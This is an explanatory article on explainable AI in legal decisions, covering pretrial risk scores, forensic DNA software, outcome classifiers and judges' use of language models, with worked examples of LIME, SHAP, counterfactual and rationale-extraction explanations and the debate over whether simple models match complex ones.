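# Explainable AI in legal decision-making: responsibility for errors and the requirements of law

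## What is explainable AI, and which legal tools raise the question?

Explainable AI is a set of methods and designs meant to help people understand why an artificial intelligence (AI) system gave a particular output. It became a legal subject as courts, forensic laboratories and public agencies began using software that scores defendants, analyses evidence, forecasts rulings and drafts text. The people affected by these outputs often cannot tell how the software produced them, and a judge who relies on them may not be able to tell either.

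Suppose the police arrest a man on a felony charge. Before his first hearing, a court employee enters his age and record into a program, which returns a score of 6 out of 6 for the risk that he will miss a court date. The judge reads the score along with the rest of the file and orders him held until trial. The man asks why. Someone could tell him which entries in his record raised the score, how the program turns entries into scores, or which rule of law allows a judge to hold him. These are different explanations, and he may well want more than one.

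Such scores are routine in American courts. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica, describes defendants such as Bernard Parker, whom the COMPAS software rated high risk, and Dylan Fugett, whom it rated low. Researchers still dispute the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial product whose secret formula was at issue in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case.

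### Four kinds of tool

COMPAS is a *risk assessment tool*, a system that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use statewide, is the same kind of tool with a very different design. APPR, the organisation that trains courts to use the PSA, describes it in *About the Public Safety Assessment* as a fixed and public points system. It uses nine factors, covering age, criminal history, the current charge and past court attendance, to estimate the likelihood of three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The PSA does not produce a recommendation; local officials draw up a table that matches scores to conditions of release, and the judge decides.

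Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, examined 10,872 felony cases from two districts of New Mexico, where 12 of the state's 13 districts now use the PSA. Among released defendants, 90% of those in the lowest risk class appeared in court as required, compared with 48.5% in the highest. The man with 6 out of 6 therefore belongs to a group in which nearly half appeared, and his score can't show whether he would have been among them. The tool was worse at predicting violence, and Severson and colleagues wanted decision-makers to receive more information about its uncertainty.

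*Forensic software* turns physical traces into evidence. STRmix, which untangles DNA samples that contain material from several people, is a prominent example. By its developers' own count, in STRmix's *Software Has Proven Highly Effective in Resolving Complex Mixed DNA Profiles*, 100 American laboratories use it, and it has produced results in more than 700,000 criminal cases worldwide. The program proposes hundreds of thousands of possible DNA profiles, weighs how closely each resembles the observed mixture, and then computes a likelihood ratio:

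LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Here E is the observed mixture, H₁ the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to it, and H₂ the hypothesis that an unknown person did so instead. A ratio of 1,000 means that the mixture is a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they need not be a thousand to one.

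People make many choices before the program runs. Under the NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *STRmix v 2.7 Probabilistic Genotyping Software Operating Instructions* (2026), in force since May, an analyst decides how many people contributed to the sample, edits artefacts out of the data, and may exclude an unreliable stretch of DNA if the reason is noted. A full explanation of the ratio would have to cover those decisions as well as the arithmetic.

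A *classifier of case outcomes* uses patterns in past decisions to sort a case into one of a few results, such as "claim succeeds" or "claim fails". Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, counts predicting litigation outcomes among the more substantive current uses of AI in the justice system, and mentions the hope that it could make case law more consistent. In the early 2020s, the American company Pre/Dicta began selling lawyers forecasts of how individual federal judges would rule on motions to dismiss. Such a forecast can be right for reasons that no court could adopt, since the judge's identity may predict the result better than the merits do.

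*Large language models* are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a request. Peluso Lopes cites a UNESCO survey in which 44% of judicial operators used tools such as ChatGPT in their work, and reports that some judges have used them to summarise case law and draft judgments. Senior judges in England and Wales have drawn their colleagues' attention to Copilot Chat, a private Microsoft tool (Local Government Lawyer, *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*). Scottish Legal News reported in June 2026 that the Ministry of Justice would test assistants that analyse case material and do legal research for Crown Court judges (*England*). A South African judge used ChatGPT to reconcile car payments; the judiciary's AI policy was still a draft at the time (Mawson, 2026, *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*).

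Rules elsewhere are more developed, though they are still changing. *Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026) notes that the Canadian Judicial Council issued updated guidelines in October 2026. In the same month, English and Welsh judges promised in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI would "support but not replace" judicial decision-making. AI could still influence decisions under that promise, because a judge who reads a summary instead of the file cannot see what the model left out or why.

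### Complexity and secrecy

The PSA is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. The man in the example could work out his score by hand from the points table and his own record. It is debatable whether such a simple tool counts as AI, but it marks one end of the range.

At the other end is the *black box*, a system whose workings are hidden from the person concerned. They may be hidden because they are too complex to understand or because somebody keeps them secret, and the remedies differ. A court can order a company to hand over a secret formula, but disclosure does not solve the problem of complexity. Even if the developer of a large language model published all of its billions of numerical settings, a reader of them would still not know why the model described a witness as evasive. Many commercial systems are both complex and secret, so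 disclosure removes only one of the two obstacles. Even a points table is a black box to a defendant who never receives it, which is presumably why APPR wants courts to give the scores to the person charged and the defence as well as to the judge and prosecutor.

When nobody can follow the calculation itself, the usual substitute is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of an output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. Unlike the points table, this account is separate from the calculation, so it can describe the calculation incorrectly.

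### Causes and legal reasons

The man's score has causes, such as the past missed hearings that added points, but his detention needs a justification, meaning a rule of law and findings of fact that together permit it. The Supreme Court has said that in the American law of pretrial release "liberty is the norm" and detention a limited exception. The judge therefore has to show that the exception applies to this man, and a program's score of 6 does not show that. European courts likewise must state the grounds of their decisions. This *duty to give reasons* lets the losing side, among other things, judge whether an appeal is worthwhile.

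Most explainable AI methods describe what caused an output, such as how much a given input raised it or what different input would have lowered it. An accurate description of this kind can include something no court could accept as a ground for a decision, as when a forecast depends on which judge has the case. Conversely, a judge who has already decided based on a score can write respectable legal reasons that may have had no part in the decision. Language models make it easier to confuse causes with legal reasons, because they can produce a paragraph in the style of a judgment on request. That paragraph may be legally sound but a poor explanation of what produced the model's answer.

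Causes matter to lawyers all the same. If race drove a decision, a flawless written justification does not rescue it.

### What the law asks of an explanation

The most useful attempt to say what kind of causal account the law needs is still Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, the work of a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists around Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They define an explanation as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should let an observer determine how far a given input influenced or settled the result. In practice that means answering at least one of these questions:

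- What were the main factors in the decision? The man learns that his missed hearings counted most.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Without the most recent missed hearing, would he have scored 4?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases alike? His co-defendant, with much the same record, went home.

An AI system's decision can be explained without examining the system's internal workings. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare this with human explanation, where nobody asks for the flow of signals through neurons. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an examiner can resubmit the same application with only the race changed and compare the results, without the company having to reveal its trade secrets.

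They also define the idea formally, with f as the system and x as the man's inputs. The explanation supplies a simpler rule, eₓ, which is faithful in his case if eₓ(x′) = f(x′) for x itself and for inputs x′ that differ only slightly from x, such as the same record minus one missed hearing. A regulator could measure how often that equation holds, and could require explanations in only some proportion of cases if requiring them in all would reduce accuracy too much. The test is modest because it compares only outputs. A rule can match the system's outputs for the man's record and similar ones while misdescribing how the system works.

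In practice, someone also has to store the inputs at the time. A human decision-maker does this more or less automatically, but a computer system does it only if its designers planned for it. Someone also has to know in advance which concepts will matter, though parties to litigation often discover them only afterwards. And a system that never receives a person's race can reconstruct it from other data, so testing for discrimination requires a record of race. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues had no race or ethnicity data for 64.6% of their sample, so they could not compare the PSA's performance across groups.

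The scheme predates judges' use of chatbots and fits scores and classifications best, because a reader can change one input and see whether the result changes. A language model may word its summary differently on a second run with identical inputs, so it is hard to tell what effect a changed input had.

Explanations take time and money, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that existing legal practice requires them under three conditions. The decision must affect someone other than the person who made it. There must be some value in knowing whether it was mistaken, normally because a remedy exists or because future decisions could improve. And there must be some reason to suspect a mistake, such as doubtful inputs, a result that makes no sense, or distrust of the decision-maker's motives. These conditions are matters of degree, so a serious injury that can be remedied may make up for weak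 grounds for suspicion. They recommend that, for now, AI systems provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a human, because officials could otherwise use the software to avoid accounting for their decisions.

The suspicion requirement is hard to meet when the decision-maker is a black box. The detained man has clearly been harmed and, if he can seek review, could use an explanation, but he has seen only a number, which gives him little reason to suspect an error. Doshi-Velez and colleagues' own survey of American law contains a partial answer. A judge who passes a criminal sentence has to explain it so that the defendant can detect a mistake, and the defendant need not point to one first. (Juries never have to explain their decisions.) Pretrial detention seems much closer to a sentence than to a routine procedural ruling, so the same rule would suit it.

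### Who asks, and what for

People other than the defendant can also use an explanation, and an explanation that satisfies one person may be useless to another.

| Who asks | What they want to know | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Litigant | Which facts counted against me, and are they true? | Correct the record, argue back, appeal |
| Judge | How far can I rely on this output in this case? | Give it more weight, less, or none |
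| Appeal court | Did the decision rest on lawful grounds and on the evidence? | Uphold it, change it or send it back |
| Agency that uses the system | Can we defend these results, and do our staff apply them consistently? | Change the policy or drop the system |
| Developer | Where does the system go wrong? | Repair the data or the model |
| Regulator | Does the system obey the law across all its cases? | Order changes, impose penalties |

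A developer may want thousands of test results, broken down by type of error, while the litigant wants to know about one missed hearing, which may have been for another man of the same name.

If it did, he can pursue three things. *Contestation* means challenging a decision, its inputs or the system behind it in front of someone who can change the result. He does this by asking the court to correct his record and reconsider his release. *Accountability* is a duty to answer for a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The judge answers to an appeal court, and the agency that kept the faulty record may have to answer to a regulator. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm, here the weeks he spent in jail.

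A person may win his release by contesting the score and still find no one who owes him damages. The two claims also depend on explanation to different extents. Contesting the score is very hard without knowing what went into it. Under strict liability, however, the defendant pays for causing the injury whether or not anyone was at fault, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that the reasons for the decision then become irrelevant. For example, a person hurt by a badly designed product can recover damages without learning how the manufacturer chose the design.

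## How is an explanation of an AI output produced?

A defendant who wants to contest a score first needs someone to explain it. The six common methods for doing this differ in what they reveal and how much access to the system they need. These differences are easiest to see by applying all six methods to the same case.

In an invented example, a system estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date from two inputs: an earlier missed court date (A) and a pending charge (B). It labels the defendant "high risk" if the estimate is 0.50 or above.

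| Defendant has | Estimated risk | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | Not high |
| A only | 0.30 | Not high |
| B only | 0.20 | Not high |
| Both | 0.60 | High |

Our defendant has both a missed court date and a pending charge. These inputs reinforce each other. A missed court date adds 0.20 to the risk of someone without a pending charge, but 0.40 to the risk of someone with one. This interaction causes most of the difficulty in explaining this tiny system.

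The four rows of the table describe the system's behavior completely, so anyone can check each explanation against them. This is rarely possible for real systems. With thirty yes/no inputs, the same table would have more than a billion rows.

### Reading the model itself

If the model is an interpretable one, the explanation is simply the calculation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the whole of it for the PSA, the points system from the first section. These are the points for the risk of missing a court date:

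| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Pending charge at the time of the arrest | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more in the past two years | 4 |
| A missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

A second table converts the total into the score that the judge reads. Zero points give a score of 1, one point gives 2, two points give 3, three or four give 4, five or six give 5, and seven give 6.

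Suppose our defendant's missed court date was recent and he has no convictions. He gets 2 points for the missed date and 1 for the pending charge, and the total of 3 gives him a score of 4. Without the missed date he would have 1 point and a score of 2, and without the pending charge he would have 2 points and a score of 3. The missed date adds two points whether or not he has a pending charge, so the PSA doesn't have the kind of interaction we built into the invented system.

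The man who scored 6 out of 6 can learn even more, because only one combination of factors adds up to the seven points needed for that score. He must have a pending charge, a conviction, an old missed court date and at least two recent missed dates. If he has exactly two recent missed dates and one belongs to another person with the same name, correcting the record lowers his total to five points and his score to 5. If he has three, the correction does not change his points or his score.

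To check his assessment, a defendant needs the published table and his own entries. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) obliges courts to print the result for each of the nine factors on every assessment. Staff must add up the points with software to avoid human error, but a defendant can still check the software's result by hand.

The points table doesn't explain how events become entries. Those rules take up several pages of Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), and a defendant who reads only the table could easily miss his best argument. A missed hearing counts only if the court reacted, for example by issuing a warrant, and it doesn't count if the person was in jail at the time. It does count even if the case later collapsed. A charge on hold under a deferral scheme is still "pending", but a warrant the person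 had never heard about is not. Assessors may use only official records, not anything the defendant says in an interview.

The table also omits the data used to set the points, so he can see that a second recent missed court date adds two more points but can't tell whether it should. It doesn't show how the score leads to a recommendation either, because that step uses a separate local table.

### Local approximation: LIME

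Many models are too complex to read. One response is to leave the model alone and build a simple imitation of it that only has to work for cases like the defendant's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It is a post-hoc explanation and proceeds as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some of its features switched off.
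2. Run every copy through the system and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real case.
4. Fit a simple rule to the weighted results, usually a sum in which each feature has one number.

In symbols, f is the system, g the simple rule, π(z) the weight of copy z, and Ω(g) a penalty for complexity. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

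The first part measures how much the rule's outputs differ from the system's on inputs close to the case. The second keeps the rule short, usually by limiting the number of features it can use.

In the example there are only four possible copies, counting the original. Let the weight halve with each change. The best-fitting rule is then

g = 0.011 + 0.333 (if A) + 0.233 (if B)

| Copy | Weight | System's risk | Rule's risk |
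|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.60 | 0.578 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.344 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.244 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

The defendant learns that both inputs raised his score and that the missed court date mattered more. An output like this, which gives a number for each input's share in the result, is called a *feature attribution*. He does not learn that the two inputs reinforce each other, because a rule with one fixed number per input cannot express this. The rule is therefore slightly wrong everywhere, including in the defendant's own case. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the explanation can include the size of this error, and it seems that a court should ask for at least that.

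The numbers also depend on what counts as "close". If all four copies had equal weight, A would get 0.30 and B 0.20. If the copy with neither input had almost no weight, A would get 0.40 and B 0.30, and the rule would predict a risk of minus 0.10 for people with neither input. The numbers change even though the system is the same in each case, because they depend on weights that somebody chose, and the defendant will not normally be told about that choice.

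LIME needs only the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, so an expert for the defence could run it without the source code if the company allowed enough queries. Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain an output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input.

The method can also expose a model that gives correct answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A classifier of case outcomes could rely on a court's letterhead in the same way, and the problem would not show in its accuracy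 figure.

### Shapley values: SHAP

LIME leaves open how to choose the weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) chooses them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The paper's method, SHAP, treats the inputs as players and the risk score as the payoff. It starts from a reference case, adds the defendant's inputs one at a time, and records how much the risk score changes at each step. Because the change depends on the order in which inputs are added, SHAP averages each input's change over every possible order.

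The formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the risk when only the inputs in S have the defendant's values and the rest have the reference's. The second bracket is the rise from adding i. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs that share is always ½.

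Take a person with neither A nor B as the reference:

| Order | Rise from A | Rise from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B first, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | **0.30** | **0.20** |

The two contributions add up to 0.50, the difference between the defendant's 0.60 and the reference person's 0.10. A alone adds 0.20, B alone adds 0.10, and having both adds a further 0.20, which SHAP splits equally between them.

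The exact sum is one of three properties that Lundberg and Lee want an attribution to have. The second is that an input missing from the case gets zero. The third is that if the model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall. They prove that, among methods that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy all three. The result applies only once someone has defined v by deciding what it means for an input to be "absent".

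The choice of reference can change the explanation completely. If the defendant is compared with a person who has a pending charge but no missed court date, the missed date gets 0.40 and the pending charge gets nothing. Lundberg and Lee start from the average prediction instead. If all four combinations of the two inputs were equally common, the average risk would be 0.30, and the missed date would get 0.175 and the pending charge 0.125. Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through a similar two-input case in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that such answers do not contradict each other, since each makes a different comparison. That is correct, but it does little to reassure a litigant whose opponent chose the comparison. An attribution in a court file should therefore identify its reference person.

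Correlations between inputs are another complication. For example, people who have missed a court date may be more likely to have a pending charge. An analyst can fill in a missing input using data from the whole population, or only from people who resemble the defendant in the inputs already added. Sarpong and Commey note that these two approaches agree only if the inputs are independent. The first can also require the system to score combinations of inputs that almost never occur.

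SHAP values show how a system's output divides among its inputs relative to a stated reference. They are easy to mistake for the effect of removing an input. The missed court date contributed 0.30 to the defendant's risk of 0.60, but without it his risk would have been 0.20, not 0.30. The 0.30 is an average over the two orders in which the two factors can be added, and removing the missed court date from a person who has both factors corresponds to only one of those orders. The averages hide the interaction between the factors and the threshold of 0.50.

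Calculating exact Shapley values requires the system's output for every combination of inputs, which is 512 combinations for nine yes/no inputs. Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible for more than about twenty inputs. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, tests a sample of combinations instead. It is essentially LIME with a particular set of weights, which make the simple rule match the system's output exactly for the defendant and for the reference case. Like LIME, it only requires the ability to query the system. TreeSHAP, a faster variant, calculates exact values for models made of decision trees, but requires access to the trees.

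Computing Shapley values is redundant for a plain points table. When the baseline is a person with a clean record, the Shapley values of the PSA's raw points are the points themselves, 2 for the missed court date and 1 for the pending charge.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states which change in the inputs would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding how the bank's model works. Wachter and colleagues wanted people to receive such explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not, partly because companies could supply them without revealing trade secrets.

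Since countless changes might reverse a decision, the method searches for the smallest. Let x be the person's actual inputs, x′ the altered ones, y′ the desired output, and d(x, x′) the distance between the two sets of inputs. The search minimises over x′

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes differing from the real person. The computer solves this repeatedly with an increasing λ, which raises the penalty for missing the desired output, and stops when f(x′) is close enough to y′.

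To explain an output, the computer changes the data given to the model and keeps the model's settings fixed. This is the reverse of training, in which the computer adjusts the settings and the data stay fixed.

In the example the target is any risk below 0.50, and there are only three changes to try:

- Without A the risk is 0.20, after one change.
- Without B the risk is 0.30, after one change.
- Without either the risk is 0.10, after two changes.

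The first two changes tie for the smallest, so the defendant can receive two counterfactuals: "If you had not missed a court date, you would not have been high risk", and "If you had not had a pending charge, you would not have been high risk". Together they show that neither input was enough on its own to produce the label, which the attributions did not show. SHAP ranks the missed court date above the pending charge, but changing either one would have avoided the label.

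With both counterfactuals, a defence lawyer can challenge whichever entry is weaker. Suppose the "pending charge" turns out to be a warrant that nobody served on her client. Under the PSA's scoring rules it would not count, and if the invented system followed the same rules, his risk would drop to 0.30. If she had received only the first counterfactual, she might have spent her time disputing a court date that he really did miss. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals for roughly this reason.

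Counterfactuals are less useful as advice, because a person cannot change past events such as a missed hearing. Counterfactuals also don't show how much each input mattered or how far above the threshold the person was, and an input that appears in none of them may still have affected the output.

The explanation depends heavily on how the analyst measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. This favours explanations that change only a few inputs. But the typical variation of a yes/no input is zero whenever more than half of people have the same answer, and one can't divide by zero, so in our example it is better to count the changes.

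A counterfactual explanation can be nonsensical if the search for it is poorly designed. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year marks from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With a crude measure of how far the inputs had been changed, one student needed a grade average of 8.4. The search also gave some students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the search changed every black student in their examples to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. If the search had left race unchanged, the predictions could still have depended on it, because a counterfactual identifies only some of the inputs that affect a decision.

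The access required varies. For large models the search normally uses the model's gradients, meaning the rates at which the output responds to each input, so whoever runs it needs to get inside. With a handful of inputs, queries are enough. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, produced counterfactuals for the PSA by running through all possible combinations of its factors. They kept those that were consistent, differed from the real defendant in a single respect and led to a different recommendation. Sensibly, they treated the points system and the local release table as one model, since what a defendant cares about is the recommendation. (The eight judges who saw the results made no use of them.)

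### Marking the passages that mattered

One can list the inputs to a score, but much legal material is text. *Rationale extraction* means marking the parts of a document that led a classifier to its output.

One approach is to have the model select the parts of the text it will use before it makes a prediction. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) applies this to 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model reads the facts of a case and predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant claimed the state had violated. It gives each paragraph a value between 0 and 1, blanks out those that aren't above 0.5, and makes its prediction from the rest.

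During training, the model incurs a penalty if it keeps too many or too few paragraphs. This penalty is |T − (1/N) Σ zᵢ|, where T is the desired share of paragraphs to keep, N is the total number of paragraphs, and zᵢ is 1 if paragraph i is kept and 0 otherwise. Another penalty applies if the model leaves out paragraphs that would have been enough for the prediction by themselves. The penalties are meant to make the model drop the paragraph with the applicant's year of birth and keep the one describing the beating at the police station.

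A reader of the output sees whole paragraphs and knows that the model based its prediction on them. However, the model mixes in some context from the other paragraphs before it makes the selection, so its representation of a selected paragraph may include information from a discarded one. The marks also show which passages the model used, but not how it processed their content. Only the developer can use this approach, because the model has to be designed and trained for it.

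The alternative is to train the classifier first and find the important passages afterwards. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, compared two such methods on a model that predicts whether the Human Rights Court found a violation. MaRC gradually learns which parts of the text it can replace with meaningless filler without changing the prediction, and marks the rest. ISR tries several attribution methods, including LIME, on each document and uses the one whose marked words change the prediction most when removed.

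Both depend on two simple tests. A passage is *sufficient* if the classifier gives much the same output from that passage alone, and *comprehensive* if the output changes a lot once the passage is gone. Suppose the invented system read a file in which one sentence mentions the missed court date, another the pending charge, and the rest is irrelevant:

| Marked passage | Risk from it alone | Risk without it |
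|---|---|---|
| Sentence about A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sentence about B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both sentences | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Only the two sentences together reproduce the original 0.60, and removing both lowers it the most, so a good method marks both. The defendant learns which parts of his file to dispute, but not how much each counted or why.

The two tests need only queries to the classifier, but many methods that propose passages also use its gradients or other internal values. The marked passages can be much less tidy than in this example. The two methods produced fragments such as "stated that, based", and the legal expert who assessed their output mostly found it unconvincing.

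### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can also explain its answer in ordinary sentences if the user asks for reasons. It gives them either before the answer, as a chain of intermediate steps (*chain-of-thought*), or after it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call these explanations self-explanations in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes a system for Indian appeals that produces an explanation in several stages. A first program labels each sentence of the case document by its role, such as fact, argument, precedent or ruling. A language model then extracts the parties and their positions, lists each point that a court decided, summarises the present court's ruling, and compares that summary with what the appellant wanted. The comparison yields "granted" or "dismissed". This result is partly read from the document rather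 than forecast, because the model uses the court's own findings where the document contains them. Finally, the model writes an explanation under five headings: facts, legal issues, applicable law, reasoning and conclusion.

The model receives the predicted outcome before it writes the explanation, with instructions to justify that outcome. The explanation looks like a short judgment, and a lawyer can check whether the law in it is right. Nair and Anish had three practising advocates rate the explanations for clarity, usefulness and how well they linked the facts to the outcome. None of these ratings measures whether the explanation matches the steps that produced the prediction.

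Suppose a language model had itself estimated the defendant's risk at 0.60 and, when asked why, said that he has missed court before and now has two cases to keep track of. He could respond to that reason, perhaps by showing that both hearings are on the same day in the same building. But he would not learn how much each factor contributed to the score, what threshold applied, or whether the number of cases affected the 0.60 at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the model generates its reasons by the same process as its answer, without access to a record of how it reached that answer. Asking for reasons may also change the answer. Such explanations still have some value as evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they helped other models predict what the first model would do, although some were seriously misleading.

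Anyone who can type a question can get an explanation, which is a large part of the appeal. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating the explanation as an argument for a human to assess.

They also think language models could be used to put the output of other methods into plain words, provided that something checks the wording against the original. The check is necessary because, in the example, a model given SHAP's figure of 0.30 for the missed court date could easily write a fluent sentence saying that the defendant's risk would have been 0.30 without it, when the correct figure is 0.20.

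## Must an accurate model be too complex for ordinary people?

Most of these methods would be unnecessary if courts used only readable models, such as the PSA's points table. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. If a complex model finds patterns that a short table misses, a court that uses only readable models will jail more people needlessly or release more who go on to offend. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in a famous 2001 paper that this trade-off exists. The law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin think it is a myth. They complain that critics of black boxes believe it as readily as defenders do (Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*).

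### COMPAS and its simple rivals

COMPAS is a good test of the claim because it collects so much information. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, including how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The program turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10, where 5 to 7 means medium risk and 8 to 10 means high.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared the COMPAS risk-assessment software with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 participants online, each of whom read short descriptions of 50 defendants, drawn from a set of 1,000 in Broward County, Florida. Each description gave seven facts covering the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within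 two years, and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Dressel and Farid also built a formula with only two inputs, age and the number of prior convictions.

A team that included Rudin had already tried a different kind of simple model. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that looks for the best short list of if-then rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints the whole of one model it produced from the Broward County data:

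1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like something a police sergeant might have made up, but the algorithm found it by minimising

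(share of past cases the list gets wrong) + λ · (number of rules)

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. In the comparison with COMPAS it was 0.005, so a rule had to lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be included.

The figures below come from the CORELS paper, Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), GCN (2018), and *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), a later replication by Lin, Jung and colleagues.

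| Predictor | Inputs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| "No new arrest" for everyone | 0 | 52% |
| Online participants, on average | 7 | 62% |
| COMPAS | 137 | 65% |
| CORELS rule lists | 3 | 66.5% |
| Two-input formula | 2 | 67% |
| Online participants, answers pooled | 7 | 67% |

The methods in the last four rows are almost equally accurate, though the rule lists were tested on slightly different cases, on which COMPAS got 66%. The first row shows the accuracy of predicting that no defendant would be arrested again, which is 52% because 48% of them were. None of the other methods improves on that by more than about 15 points, and all of them are wrong about a third of the time.

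The finding about untrained people drew a sharp reply. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, pointed out that the participants saw only facts already known to predict reoffending and received constant feedback, whereas a judge reads a thick file and rarely learns what happened afterwards. COMPAS also did beat the average individual, by a small but statistically significant margin. (Less convincingly, they suggested that a five-dollar bonus for accuracy had sent participants off to search the internet.)

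Lin and colleagues then tested the first two objections with 645 new participants. Under the original conditions, they got much the same result as Dressel and Farid, but people did worse than the algorithms on three other sets of cases. When predicting arrests for violence, for example, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without.

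So the claim about people holds only in favourable conditions, but the claim about simple formulas has held up better. Lin and colleagues fitted their own logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, to the facts that participants saw. It scored 68% on the original cases and equalled COMPAS on violence. But two inputs are not always enough. On other data, adding ten facts about things like work and drinking improved the regression's ranking of people by risk, though the model was still a weighted sum, with fifteen inputs instead of five.

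According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company published the formula. Holsinger and colleagues add that relatively few of its many questions affect the overall risk score, so "137 inputs against two" exaggerates the contrast. Because COMPAS may not be very complex, the comparison shows that defendants gain no accuracy from its secrecy, but it doesn't show that complexity is useless. Showing that requires comparing simple models with complex ones, and Rudin cites studies that did this for many types of crime and found about equal accuracy.

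### Why simple models can keep up

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why an accurate simple model is likely to exist when outcomes are noisy. Two men with identical records may fare differently because one of them finds a job or moves away from his old friends, and the court's data contain neither event. A very flexible model will fit these chance differences in its training data and then do badly on new cases, so the analyst has to restrict it to simpler patterns. Many different models then perform about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect, and some of them are probably simple.

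Rudin argues that readability can even improve accuracy. When her team predicted manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data.

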